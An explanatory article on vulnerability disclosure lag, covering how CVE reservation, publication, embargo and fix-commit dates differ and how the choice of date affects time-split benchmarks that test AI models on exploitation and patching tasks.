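# Vulnerability disclosure lag and the dating of CVEs in time-split cyber benchmarks

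## CVE records, vulnerability databases and benchmarks split by time

Vulnerability disclosure lag is the time between successive events in the life of a software flaw, such as its discovery and its repair, or its repair and its appearance in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the main public catalogue of such flaws. Security teams watch these gaps because attackers can use them. More recently, the gaps have also begun to matter to people who test AI models on security work. They build many of their tasks from past vulnerabilities and sort the tasks by date to separate out those that a model could have met in its training data. But a vulnerability has several dates, which can lie weeks or months apart, and the choice of date can decide whether a task counts as new to the model.

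### Vulnerabilities, patches and proofs of concept

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that lets someone violate a security policy. An attacker can use a vulnerability to read private data, make unauthorized changes or stop the product from working. CVE-2024-4223, a typical case, affects Tutor LMS, an add-on for WordPress websites. Several of its functions did not check whether the caller had permission, so a visitor who had not logged in could add, change or delete data.

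A patch, or fix, is a code change that removes the vulnerability. Open-source projects usually keep their source code and its history public, so the patch appears there as a "commit", a recorded edit that anyone can read. A reader who compares the code before and after can often work out what was wrong. In *CVE-Bench*, for example, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) used the published patch for the Tutor LMS flaw to find the vulnerable page in the site's administration area, then wrote a request that bypassed WordPress's authentication and deleted entries from the database.

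Their request is also an example of a proof of concept, an input or procedure that shows a flaw to be real. Many do much less. A malformed file that crashes a program is enough to show that a bug exists, even if nobody has yet worked out how to exploit it. In *SoK*, a survey of what AI systems can do in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) call a proof of concept a "proof of vulnerability" and count a working exploit as one form of it.

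### How a CVE record comes about

The CVE Program gives vulnerabilities common identifiers so that vendors, researchers and system administrators can be sure they are talking about the same flaw. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the programme dates from 1999, and MITRE maintains it with sponsorship from the US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Each vulnerability gets an identifier of the form CVE-year-number and eventually a CVE record, which is a public entry with a description and references. The record must name at least one affected product and give the type or cause of the flaw, or state that the cause is unclear.

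MITRE writes some of these records, but most come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that the programme allows to assign identifiers and publish records within an agreed scope. Many CNAs are software vendors that cover their own products; others are open-source foundations, research groups, bug bounty companies and national response teams.

First, someone reports a flaw to a CNA, which judges whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, reserves an identifier. The entry in the CVE List, the programme's official catalogue, then carries only the mark RESERVED, so the public learns nothing about the flaw from it. When the CNA later publishes the record, a description and links replace the mark, according to NIST's *CVE FAQs*. A CNA can reserve an identifier while a vendor is still preparing a fix, provided that it expects the flaw to become public. If nobody discloses the flaw,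 the CNA must reject the identifier.

Under CVE Program rules, a CNA that has made an identifier public should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. This deadline runs from the disclosure of the identifier, so if a project merges a fix without mentioning one, the record may follow much later without breaking the rule. The year in the identifier is also little help with dating, because the CNA may use the year of disclosure, publication or reservation.

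Benchmark builders have plenty of CVE records to build tests from. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 records that CNAs published between January and October 2026, more than twice as many as in the same months of 2025.

### How the databases copy from one another

Most people who build benchmarks use the CVE List along with databases that copy it, add to it, and in some cases take data from one another.

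The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, is the closest copy of the CVE List. NIST keeps the two synchronised, so a new record typically appears in the NVD within an hour of publication. NIST then adds its own analysis, such as a severity score and a structured list of affected products, to some records. This step is called "enrichment". Since April 2026, NIST has promptly enriched only records that meet certain priority criteria (NIST, 2026).

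GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, organises the GitHub Advisory Database around packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Its reviewed advisories come from the NVD, the databases of particular programming languages, and reports that users file on GitHub itself. GitHub also publishes unreviewed advisories, which it imports automatically from the NVD. Every entry receives an identifier that begins with GHSA, whether or not it also has a CVE number.

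OSV (Open Source Vulnerability) is a shared data format, and OSV.dev is a database that collects entries in that format. OSV's *Data sources* lists the GitHub Advisory Database, the Python, Go and Rust databases, and OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds automatically generated inputs to open-source programs to find crashes. The OSV team also converts advisories from the Linux distributions Debian and Alpine. It is less clear whether OSV.dev takes entries directly from the NVD. DZone's *making sense of open source vulnerability databases* includes the NVD among OSV.dev's sources, but OSV's own list does not.

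The record of a flaw in a Python package might travel from the CVE List to the NVD, then to GitHub and on to OSV. It might equally start as an advisory on GitHub, which is one of the largest CNAs, and reach the CVE List afterwards. Each database can attach its own publication date. If a benchmark builder finds roughly the same date in three databases, two of those dates may therefore be copies of the third. All three can also be later than the day the fix appeared in the package's public code.

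### What the benchmarks ask of a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Past vulnerabilities are suitable tasks because the tester already knows where the flaw is, has the patch, and can often get a proof of concept to check against.

Some tasks require a model to find a flaw, given only a codebase or a running service. Others require it to reproduce a flaw by turning a description or a suspicion into an input that triggers the bug. Exploitation tasks require an attack that achieves a goal. Patching tasks give the model the flaw, usually with its proof of concept, and require a fix that removes the cause without breaking the software. Lbath and colleagues note that a correct patch must pass the proof of concept and the project's tests, but passing them does not prove that a patch is correct.

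CVE-Bench is an exploitation benchmark built from web application vulnerabilities in the NVD. Zhu and colleagues took vulnerabilities with CVE publication dates between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept 40 that they could reproduce. For each, they set up an isolated copy of the vulnerable site. The model succeeds if it carries out any one of eight attacks, such as logging in as the administrator or making the site unresponsive, and a program checks the result. To show that every task was solvable, the team also built reference exploits, which took 5 to 24 hours per vulnerability. They used published proofs of concept where these existed and otherwise worked from the description and any patch.

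The benchmark has two settings. In the "one-day" setting, the model receives the NVD's description of the flaw, as an attacker would shortly after disclosure. In the "zero-day" setting, it is told the goal and how to reach the site, and has to discover the flaw.

The testers built their reference exploits from public material, and language models learn from large collections of public text and code. If a model's training data included the patch or a write-up of the attack, the model may be able to recall part of the solution. Its score then reflects memory as well as skill, and overstates how well the model would do on a flaw that nobody has described.

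How much a leak helps a model depends on the task. For a patching task, the fix commit is the answer or close to it. For a reproduction task, the most damaging leak is the proof of concept. In CVE-Bench, a model that remembers the NVD description is in effect attempting the one-day version of a task when the testers believe they are giving it the zero-day version. In the one-day setting, remembering the description adds nothing because the instructions already include it, but remembering an exploit would still help.

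A few such cases can change the result of a small benchmark. With 40 tasks, each is worth 2.5 percentage points. The best agents Zhu and colleagues tested, using the models of that time, solved up to 13% in the one-day setting, or about five tasks. If an agent had solved two of those five from memory, it would have scored only about 8% without that help.

### The time split

One remedy is to use only vulnerabilities too recent to appear in the model's training data. This requires the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which, according to its developer, that data contains little or nothing. The developer's date is an approximation, possibly a rough one. In a time split, the tester dates each task and sorts the tasks into those before and after the cutoff. The tester treats the post-cutoff tasks as unseen, and may compare the model's scores on the two groups to judge how much memory contributes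 to the pre-cutoff score.

The reasoning behind a time split is sound for a single document. If the training data ends in April, it cannot contain an article first written in May. But a vulnerability is described in many documents, which appear on different days. The split therefore needs a rule for choosing one date for each task, and that rule can put a task on the wrong side of the cutoff even when all the dates are accurate.

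Suppose the maintainers of an image library merge a fix on 12 March. The public commit adds a missing length check. A developer then trains a model on data up to 30 April. On 20 May a CNA publishes the CVE record for the flaw, and a few months later a tester adds the flaw to a benchmark.

The task falls after the cutoff and counts as unseen if the tester dates it by its CVE record, but it falls before the cutoff if the tester dates it by the fix. Whichever date the tester uses, the fix could have entered the training data up to seven weeks before the cutoff. The model may still not have learned the fix, since much public code never enters a given training set and a model may not retain what does. But the tester cannot conclude from the CVE date alone that the model could not have seen it.

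### The order in which the dates usually fall

The March-to-May sequence is an ordinary one. When a finder and a maintainer cooperate, the finder keeps the details private for a fixed period, commonly 90 days, while the maintainer prepares a fix. The events then tend to come in this order:

1. A programmer introduces the flaw, often years before anyone notices.
2. Someone discovers it and reports it privately.
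3. A CNA reserves an identifier.
4. The maintainer merges a fix and releases a version that contains it.
5. The vendor or project publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and its fix.
6. The CNA publishes the CVE record, and the NVD copies it.
7. NIST enriches the record, if it does so at all.

Nothing guarantees this order. The CVE Program does not prescribe a disclosure policy, and it instructs CNAs to assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available, so a record can precede the patch. An advisory can also precede the record, a situation known as "Reserved but Public", and the CVE Program provides a form for reporting such cases. In IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), Eylam Milner, technology chief of a company that is a CNA, said that some vulnerabilities receive a CVE almost immediately and others after weeks or months, depending on who handles them.

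Attacks can also come before the CVE record. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities for which it has reliable evidence of an attack. Lbath and colleagues found that, among vulnerabilities CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record, 24 to 30% in each year from 2022 to 2026 were in the catalogue on or before the day of the record. News reports can also come first. In November 2026, Hackaday's weekly column *This Week In Security* (2026) covered a flaw in the remote-login software OpenSSH that let an attacker into certain accounts with any sufficiently long password. The following week's column added that the flaw now had a CVE identifier.

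## Dates before anything is public: introduction, discovery, private report and CVE reservation

A vulnerability can exist for years before it becomes public. Four dates usually fall in this period: when the flaw entered the code, when someone found it, when the finder told the maintainer, and when a CNA reserved a CVE identifier. Only the reservation date is available for nearly every CVE record. It depends more on a CNA's paperwork than on what anyone knew about the flaw, but benchmark builders who want an early date may use it because it is so widely available.

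### When the flaw entered the code

The introduction date is the day a programmer added the faulty code or, in coarser data, the day of the first release that contained it. Nobody knows at the time that the code is faulty, so someone has to work out the date later, either by tracing the history of the lines that the fix changed or by checking which older releases have the flaw.

Most software has no usable record of this work. Lbath and colleagues could establish the age of the flaw for most CVE records about the Linux kernel, but for only 2 to 3% of other CVE records.

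In *CVE Breadcrumbs*, Garcia, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated introduction dates for the Apache Software Foundation's Java libraries. They ran a vulnerability scanner over 574,581 library files and noted the earliest release in which the scanner reported each of 1,285 CVEs. On average, that release came out 2,104 days (almost six years) before the NVD published the CVE. The longest gap was 6,752 days (more than 18 years).

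Some of the gaps were negative. The lowest, −3,739 days, would mean that the flaw appeared in the NVD ten years before the first affected release. Garcia and colleagues found the highest and lowest values in the same early release of the Cocoon library, which suggests that the file dates or the scanner's matches were wrong. The average is probably a fair sign that flaws in these libraries stay hidden for years, but the introduction date of any single flaw needs checking by hand.

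A benchmark task can still be valid if its vulnerability was introduced before the model's knowledge cutoff. If the project is open source, the model may well have trained on the vulnerable code, but that code was not labeled as vulnerable. A model that finds the flaw by reading the code has still found it on its own. An introduction date after the cutoff would be very strong evidence that the task is new, since nobody could have described a flaw in code that did not exist. If the Apache average is typical, though, few tasks would meet that condition.

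### When someone found it

The discovery date is the day someone first recognised the flaw. Often only the finder knows that date. Finders sometimes give it in a blog post or an advisory's timeline, but a CVE record need not include it.

The discovery date can also be ambiguous. If an automated tool crashes a program in March and an engineer realises in June that an attacker could use the crash, either date could count as the discovery.

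Anthropic (2026) publishes an unusually systematic set of discovery dates. The company uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software and lists each finding in a public ledger. At first, an entry shows only a date and a hash, a string of characters that is computed from the details of the finding but does not reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company has not changed them. Anthropic adds the discovery date after reporting the flaw to the maintainer, and names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends.

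Each hash is good evidence of what Anthropic found but weaker evidence of exactly when, because the date beside it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the pages for individual findings used to show when someone reported the finding to an internal tracker, but now show when someone "discovered or logged" it, which can be earlier. A switch from Pacific Time to UTC also moved some dates by a day.

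A discovery date also records only when one finder found the flaw, and someone else may have found it earlier. VulnCheck, a company that collects data on vulnerabilities, noticed several entries in Anthropic's ledger where a patch seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. The maintainers may have fixed these flaws independently, or another finder may have reported them. VulnCheck compares them with a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the security company AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. In such cases, the fix can be public before the report that a benchmark builder has on file, and possibly before the finder who made that report discovered the flaw.

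Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-day vulnerabilities in a year. It predates AI systems that can search many projects at once, so it may now be too low.

### The private report and the embargo

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder sends the maintainer a private report, usually with a proof of concept, and sets a deadline for publishing the details. Both sides keep the vulnerability secret while the maintainer checks the report and prepares a fix. This period, called the embargo, normally ends when the maintainer releases the fix and publishes an advisory. If the deadline passes without a fix, the finder publishes the details so that users don't remain exposed indefinitely without knowing it.

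The report date is usually the best documented of the private dates, because the finder and the recipient both have a copy of the report and the disclosure deadline runs from the day it was sent. Whether outsiders can see the date depends on the programme.

Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor has no fix by then, the team publishes the details. If the vendor produces a fix in time, the team waits up to 30 more days so that users can install it. Details of a flaw fixed on day 20 may therefore appear on day 50, and details of one fixed on day 89 may appear on day 119. A vendor that needs slightly longer can ask for 14 extra days, and the team then publishes on day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

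Google Project Zero (2019) counts ten extensions to its 90-day disclosure deadline in 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws whose details came out 216 days after they were reported.

Since July 2025, Project Zero's policy has also been to announce each report within about a week, naming the vendor, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). This is meant to alert companies that build the affected component into their own products, because they often take a long time to pass a fix on to users. The announcement contains no technical details or proof of concept.

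Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) publishes report dates while the flaws are still secret. For example, it lists a report about "Image Codecs" that Apple received on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. A model trained on this page would learn that Apple had a problem somewhere in its image software. That would hardly help it find the flaw, so the entry does not count as a public description for a time split.

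OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated service for finding crashes, also has a 90-day deadline. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, allows 120 days. The table below compares these deadlines with how long fixes have taken. Lbath and colleagues compiled the figures for OSS-Fuzz and the Zero Day Initiative, and the Project Zero median comes from the entries on its 2026 list as of 3 November.

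| Programme | Deadline | Time from private report to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | Median of 42 days for 57 fixed reports |
| OSS-Fuzz | 90 days | 71% of 23,907 reports fixed within 90 days (2021 figures) |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | Median of 96 to 119 days in each year from 2016 to 2026 |

The medians cover only flaws that vendors have fixed. Project Zero's list also had 44 open reports within their deadline and 6 past it, so the median will probably rise once those are fixed. Among the fixed reports, the fastest fix, for a flaw in the font library FreeType, came the same day, and the slowest, for one in a graphics processor, took 101 days. A benchmark builder therefore has no standard interval to subtract from the date of a fix to estimate when the maintainer learned of the flaw.

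The time to fix a bug may also depend on who or what found it. Lbath and colleagues found that in 2026 Chrome's developers fixed bugs from outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days, but took 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. They do not establish why, and the two groups may contain different kinds of bugs.

An embargo also depends on nobody else finding and using the flaw. In October 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux kernel maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as public, presumably because others with similar tools could find it. If finders follow that advice, the private period for these bugs may disappear.

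### When a CNA reserved the identifier

The dateReserved field in a machine-readable CVE record shows when the identifier was reserved, and the CVE List includes it alongside the publication date. The NVD's publication date is no substitute for the reservation date, so Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (*Vulnerability Forecasting*, 2020) had to take the assignment date from MITRE's list and the publication date from the NVD to measure the lag between them.

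The dateReserved field is precise and easy to collect, but it is weak evidence of when a flaw was discovered or reported. One CNA may reserve an identifier on the day a report arrives, while another may wait until the fix is ready or until an hour before it publishes the record. A CNA that reserves a batch of identifiers in advance may even assign one reserved in January to a flaw that nobody finds until June.

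The year in a CVE number is not a reliable date either, because a CNA need not use the year of reservation. Leverett and colleagues noticed that the year in the number did not always match the year of publication.

Leverett and colleagues found a median lag of about 51 days between reservation and publication in the data available in 2020. A quarter of the records were published within about 29 hours of reservation, the fastest in 62 minutes, while another quarter took more than 160 days. A few extremely long delays, the longest of them 6,263 days (about 17 years), pulled the mean up to 162 days, slightly above the 75th percentile.

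These figures date from when the CVE Program was smaller, with 144 organisations assigning identifiers in November 2020. Publication volumes have since grown sharply, and the lag may have become longer or shorter. In the older data, switching from publication dates to reservation dates would have made half of the records more than seven weeks earlier and a quarter of them more than five months earlier.

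The benchmark builder also can't assume that no exploits appeared between a CVE's reservation and the publication of its record. Leverett and colleagues cite an analysis by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that 80% of exploits predated the CVE record, by 23 days on average. Because the median lag between reservation and publication is 51 days, many of those exploits probably appeared during that interval.

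### Why the reservation date can mislead in both directions

Suppose a model has a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. A finder reports a flaw on 20 February, and the CNA reserves an identifier the next day. Everyone keeps the embargo until 21 May, when the fix, the advisory and the CVE record appear together. The model could not have learned about the flaw from public data, because none described it before the cutoff. A tester who sorts by reservation date would still put the task in the group that the model could have seen.

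The opposite error occurs when a CVE identifier is assigned late. Suppose another project's maintainers fixed a crash in January 2025 without calling it a security problem. In June 2026, a researcher realises that attackers could have exploited the crash and requests an identifier. The CNA reserves one on 2 June and publishes the record on 3 June. The reservation date puts the task after the cutoff, although the fix had been public for more than a year before it.

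The publication date gives the same wrong answer here, because the CVE was both reserved and published late in the flaw's history. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (giovannigatti, 2026) raised this problem about a benchmark of 20 patching tasks, also called CVE-Bench but unrelated to the one by Zhu and colleagues. Sixteen of its flaws became public as CVEs after March 2026, but giovannigatti warned that the fixes could be months or years older. The fastest quarter of records in the 2020 data may include many CVEs that were reserved late in this way. A CNA that publishes within a day or so of reserving a number probably had the description ready, and the maintainer may often have released the fix already.

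If memory helps the model, these errors both tend to shrink the gap between its scores before and after the cutoff. The embargoed flaw adds an unfamiliar task to the pre-cutoff group, which tends to lower that group's score. The flaw with the late identifier adds a possibly familiar task to the post-cutoff group, which tends to raise its score. The tester may therefore miss a real effect of memory. These errors could affect SEC-bench, a benchmark that sorts its tasks by reservation date.

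A tester could correct the individual examples by looking up the dates of the fix and the advisory, but would then no longer need the reservation date. The reservation date can fall before or after the earliest public date, so it sets no limit on when a model could first have seen a description of the flaw.

### The stock of AI-found flaws awaiting disclosure

The private period matters more when it covers many flaws at once. In 2026, AI systems began to find flaws faster than people could check and fix them. Anthropic's public counts give some idea of the resulting backlog.

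In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to an open-source security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the company's first figures. By 22 May, Anthropic had "disclosed" 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or about 6%. "Disclosed" is misleading here because it means that Anthropic had told the maintainers privately. The 1,596 figure counts the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported to maintainers, although giovannigatti describes it as the number found.

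By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, and to its knowledge maintainers had patched 629. The share known to be patched had doubled to about 12%, but the number of reported vulnerabilities without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. The comparison is rough because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November totals.

More findings had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic's models had identified 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009 to be real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 through this review process. Some of the remainder were duplicates or flaws others had already reported. Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many other bugs that they have lacked the capacity to report.

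The other 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers without outside review and may contain false positives. This probably helps explain why so few have led to a patch. Lbath and colleagues calculated that maintainers had fixed 25% of the reports a security firm had reviewed and 5% of those Anthropic sent directly. The difference may also reflect age and severity, so it does not show that outside review alone gets flaws fixed faster.

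The CVE figures lag behind the patches. Across all findings, CNAs had issued 230 CVE identifiers, but Anthropic listed only about 95 of them publicly. The rest were for findings still in their disclosure period or had records that the CNA had not yet published. One finding can also have several identifiers. The ledger lists both CVE-2026-40033 and CVE-2026-44421 for a single memory error in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, so a benchmark builder who collects tasks by CVE identifier might count it twice and give it two dates. Some maintainers have also released fixes without publishing an advisory.

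A policy change will probably bunch some of the later disclosures together. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the earlier 90-day deadline for anything reported before 1 January 2027. For later reports, the company aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out, if sooner. It generally holds back full technical details for 30 days after a patch.

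Under these rules, a flaw reported on 2 November 2026 comes due on 31 January 2027, the same day as a critical flaw reported on 1 January. Flaws reported in the last days of December come due at the end of March. Extensions will spread these dates out, and CVE publication depends on the CNA, but the CVE records published in the first months of 2027 could cover flaws that Anthropic found at very different times.

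Some of those records will describe flaws that maintainers had already fixed in 2026, so their CVE dates will make them look newer than they are in a test of a model with a December 2026 cutoff. Details of the flaws that remain unpatched may be absent from the public web, but Anthropic has them on file, and a public date cannot show whether a developer trained on its own private reports.

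## When the fix becomes public: commit, merge and release dates

For most flaws in open-source software, the fix is the first thing outsiders can see, so its date is an obvious candidate to compare with a model's knowledge cutoff. Every commit carries a timestamp that is easy to collect, but it only shows when a developer's computer recorded the change. The public may have seen the change weeks earlier or later.

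### The timestamps on a fix

Most open-source projects record their commits with Git, a version-control program that gives each commit two dates. The author date shows when someone first wrote the change, and the committer date shows when someone last recorded it in its current form. The two dates start out the same, but if a maintainer later applies a contributor's patch, moves it onto a newer version of the code or copies it to another branch, Git normally keeps the author date and sets a new committer date. Git's log command shows the author date by default, so a benchmark builder who copies that date usually gets the earlier of the two.

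Git takes both dates from the clock on the developer's machine, and developers can also set either one by hand. Late publication is a bigger problem than deliberate backdating, which few maintainers are likely to do with a security fix. A commit can sit on a laptop or a company's internal server for months before the public can read it.

Outsiders can read the commit once a developer pushes (uploads) it to a public server. Git does not store the time of the push in the commit. Hosting services such as GitHub log some of this activity, but someone who downloads the repository gets only the author and committer dates.

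Merging adds the change to the project's main branch. On GitHub, a contributor usually proposes a change in a pull request, a page where others can read and discuss it. GitHub's servers record when the pull request opened and when a maintainer merged it. For a public repository, those times are much better evidence of when the change became public than the dates inside the commit, because they come from GitHub's clock. Projects that review patches by email, or whose developers push straight to the main branch, have no such record.

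The release usually comes last, when the project packages the code under a new version number and most users receive the fix. Package registries such as PyPI and npm record the time of each upload on their own servers, so a registry's release date shows that the fix was public by that day. It may have been readable in the repository for weeks before.

With closed-source software, the release is usually the first public trace of the fix. Arnold, Abbott and colleagues (2009) point out in *Security impact ratings considered harmful* that attackers can work out an exploit from a compiled update alone. A language model trained on text and source code would probably learn little from the compiled file.

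Suppose a developer writes a fix for a PDF reader on 3 March, in a private copy of the code. On 10 March a colleague rebases it onto the latest version, which resets the committer date. The maintainer pushes and merges it on 24 March, and the release follows on 7 April. The commit shows an author date of 3 March and a committer date of 10 March. Both dates place the task before a model cutoff of 15 March, although no outsider could have read the fix until nine days after the cutoff.

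### Private work, public review and backports

A commit date can be earlier or later than the date the fix became public, depending largely on where the developers did their work. GitHub lets maintainers open a temporary private fork, a hidden copy of the repository where they can prepare a fix during an embargo. When they merge the fix into the public repository, its commits can keep their dates from the private period. A benchmark builder who uses those dates may date the fix too early by almost the whole embargo.

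The Linux kernel handles ordinary changes in the opposite way, as *The Sound of Silence* (Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues, 2020) describes. A developer emails a patch to one or more of the kernel's public mailing lists, of which there were over 200. Anyone can comment, and the developer may post several revised versions. A maintainer eventually commits the patch to a repository for one part of the kernel, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, later pulls it into the main version, known as mainline. The public can therefore read the fix from the first email, before the committer date and possibly weeks before the merge. Maintainers often edit the patch or its description before committing it, which makes it hard to match a commit to the original email.

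Review on GitHub can also expose a fix early. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of CVE-2020-15163, a flaw in a Python library for secure software updates. A contributor opened a public pull request with a first patch on 4 June 2019. The project lacked people to finish the tests, so the final merge came on 7 October 2019. Public disclosure followed on 9 September 2020. A benchmark builder who used the merge date would date the fix's first public appearance four months late, or fifteen months late with the disclosure date.

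For serious security flaws, the kernel developers make an exception and discuss the patch on closed lists. This worked as intended for L1TF, a flaw in Intel processors that could leak data between virtual machines. The CVE entries were filed in December 2017, and the embargo held until 14 August 2018, when the flaw was announced and the patches entered the kernel on the same day.

Fixes are often public before the vulnerability is disclosed. Ramsauer and colleagues reasoned that a Linux kernel patch from a closed list would have no history on the public lists. They compared the kernel's commits with the mailing-list archives for the seven months before the release of Linux 5.4 and examined the commits that matched no email. Among these, they found 29 that fixed 12 vulnerabilities. Although the discussion had been secret, the fixes had been readable in the public repository for between 2 and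 179 days before disclosure.

One flaw can also have many fix commits. Kernel fixes usually enter mainline first, then the stable versions that the community supports, and finally the kernels that distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu ship. According to *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), backporting a fix, or copying it to an older version, often takes dozens of days, and some fixes wait more than half a year because someone overlooked them. Each backport is a separate commit with its own committer date.

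The delay can be much longer for a product built on someone else's code. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues, 2019) compared the dates of upstream fixes with the monthly bulletins in which Google announces Android patches. The upstream fix came a mean of 325 days before the bulletin for 144 Linux kernel flaws, and 308 days before it for 414 flaws in components from the chip maker Qualcomm. The standard deviations were about as large as the means. A benchmark builder who dates an Android kernel task by the bulletin could be almost a year late, even though the bulletin links to the older fix.

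To find when a fix first became public, a benchmark builder has to check all of these places, including the email archive or pull request, and take the earliest date on which outsiders could see it. Mainline is usually the right branch to start with, but Ramsauer and colleagues note that a patch occasionally appears in a distribution's kernel first.

### How far fixes run ahead of disclosure

Researchers can measure the gap between fix and disclosure only if they know which commit fixed the vulnerability. *PATCHSEEKER* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 93% of CVEs have no explicit link to a fix commit in the NVD. Most measurements therefore come from a well-documented minority of open-source flaws.

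The largest study of individual fixes is *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017). Li and Paxson started from 80,741 CVEs in the NVD as of December 2016 and kept the 3,094 whose references led to a fix in a Git repository they could retrieve. The table compares their result with three others.

| Study | Sample | Gap measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 CVEs in 682 repositories | Fix commit to earliest disclosure found | About 70% of fixes came before disclosure |
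| Farhang and colleagues | 954 references to Android fixes | Last fix commit to public CVE entry | Mean of 54 days |
| Nguyen and colleagues | An existing data set covering 510 repositories | Fix commit to NVD publication | 91.2% of fixes fell in the year before publication |
| Sridharkumar and colleagues | 6 CVEs with a fix before any report, from a sample chosen for long delays | Fix to disclosure | Mean of 756 days, median of 599 |

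Li and Paxson estimated the disclosure date as the earliest date they found in advisories, mailing lists, bug trackers and other databases, rather than using the CVE's publication date. For the median CVE, this estimate was 27 days before the NVD published the entry. Their 70% figure is therefore conservative for anyone who dates tasks by CVE record, since some fixes that came after the first disclosure would still have come before the record. The sample also leans towards the Linux kernel, which accounts for 917 of the CVEs.

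Li and Paxson cite earlier studies in which the fixed release and the public disclosure coincided in 60% of cases. Together with their own result, this suggests that developers commonly commit a fix publicly, then hold the announcement until a release is ready. In many projects, attackers who watch the repository get a head start of weeks or months. A company that collects public code for training gets the same early access, whether or not it is looking for security fixes.

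The Android figure of 54 days is harder to interpret because Farhang and colleagues used commit dates, and Google develops much of Android on internal servers. Google has generally released security patch source code around the time of the monthly bulletin. Some of the 54 days probably passed before any outsider could read the fix, so the public lead may have been much shorter. The standard deviation was 82 days, and 34 of the 954 references had a commit dated after the public CVE entry.

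An unusual commit can distort such an average. For example, the Android flaw CVE-2016-1621 appeared in the bulletin and in public databases in March 2016. The bulletin linked to three commits, two from January 2016 and one from June 2014. The 2014 commit produced a gap of 639 days, the second longest in the data. A builder who automatically took the earliest linked commit would have dated this task more than a year and a half before the other two commits.

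Nguyen and colleagues examined the data behind PatchFinder, an earlier tool for matching CVEs to fixes, to decide how far back their own tool should search. They found that 91.2% of fixes came within the year before the CVE was published. This figure doesn't show the typical gap, because a fix from the day before publication counts the same as one from eleven months before. The other 8.8% could be fixes from more than a year before publication or from after it.

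The 756-day mean covers only six heavily selected cases. Sridharkumar and colleagues found 42,267 CVEs with a GitHub link and kept the 20,951 for which some GitHub activity came before the NVD date. Of these, 3,228 had a gap of at least a year. They studied 94 of those by hand, and in six the fix had come before anyone reported the flaw. These six cases show that a fix can be public for years before its CVE record, but they are almost no help in estimating how often this happens.

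The counts from the earlier steps are more useful for that. About half of the CVEs with a GitHub link had an earlier public trace, and about 8% had one at least a year old. Among the 20,951 with an earlier trace, three quarters of the gaps were 150 days or less, but a minority of very long delays raised the mean to 219 days. The earliest trace could also be a bug report or a discussion, so not all of these gaps are between a fix and a CVE.

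Sridharkumar and colleagues found that in 65 of the 94 cases, the CVE entry came out long after the fix, and they could find no public discussion that explained why. In one case, developers publicly committed the fix in September 2015, almost four years before the NVD published the CVE in July 2019.

Even a modest lead of the fix over the CVE record can affect a benchmark whose tasks come from soon after the cutoff. Suppose a tester collects CVEs published evenly over the 180 days after a model's cutoff, and every fix was public 54 days before its CVE record. The fixes for CVEs published in the first 54 days, which make up 30% of the benchmark, would then have been public before the cutoff.

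A builder who wants to correct for this needs to find the fix commits, which the NVD does not provide for most CVEs. Automated matching helps only partly. PatchSeeker, a tool from Nguyen and colleagues, compares a CVE's description with the messages of possible commits. In tests, its first suggestion was correct for 58% of 84 recent CVEs with a known fix and 37% of 100 CVEs without a link to a fix. Someone would have to check the matches by hand before using their dates.

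### Fixes without a security label

Some fixes stay public for a long time without a CVE because the developers chose not to draw attention to them. If a commit message describes a security hole, attackers can read it before users have installed the update. Developers therefore sometimes write a vague message, and the result is known as a silent fix. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of CVE-2023-27898, a flaw in the automation server Jenkins that let attackers plant malicious scripts in a web page. The commit message was just a ticket number, SECURITY-3037, from which readers could tell that the change concerned security but not what was wrong. They could learn more from the code, which added a function that neutralises special characters, a standard defence against this type of attack.

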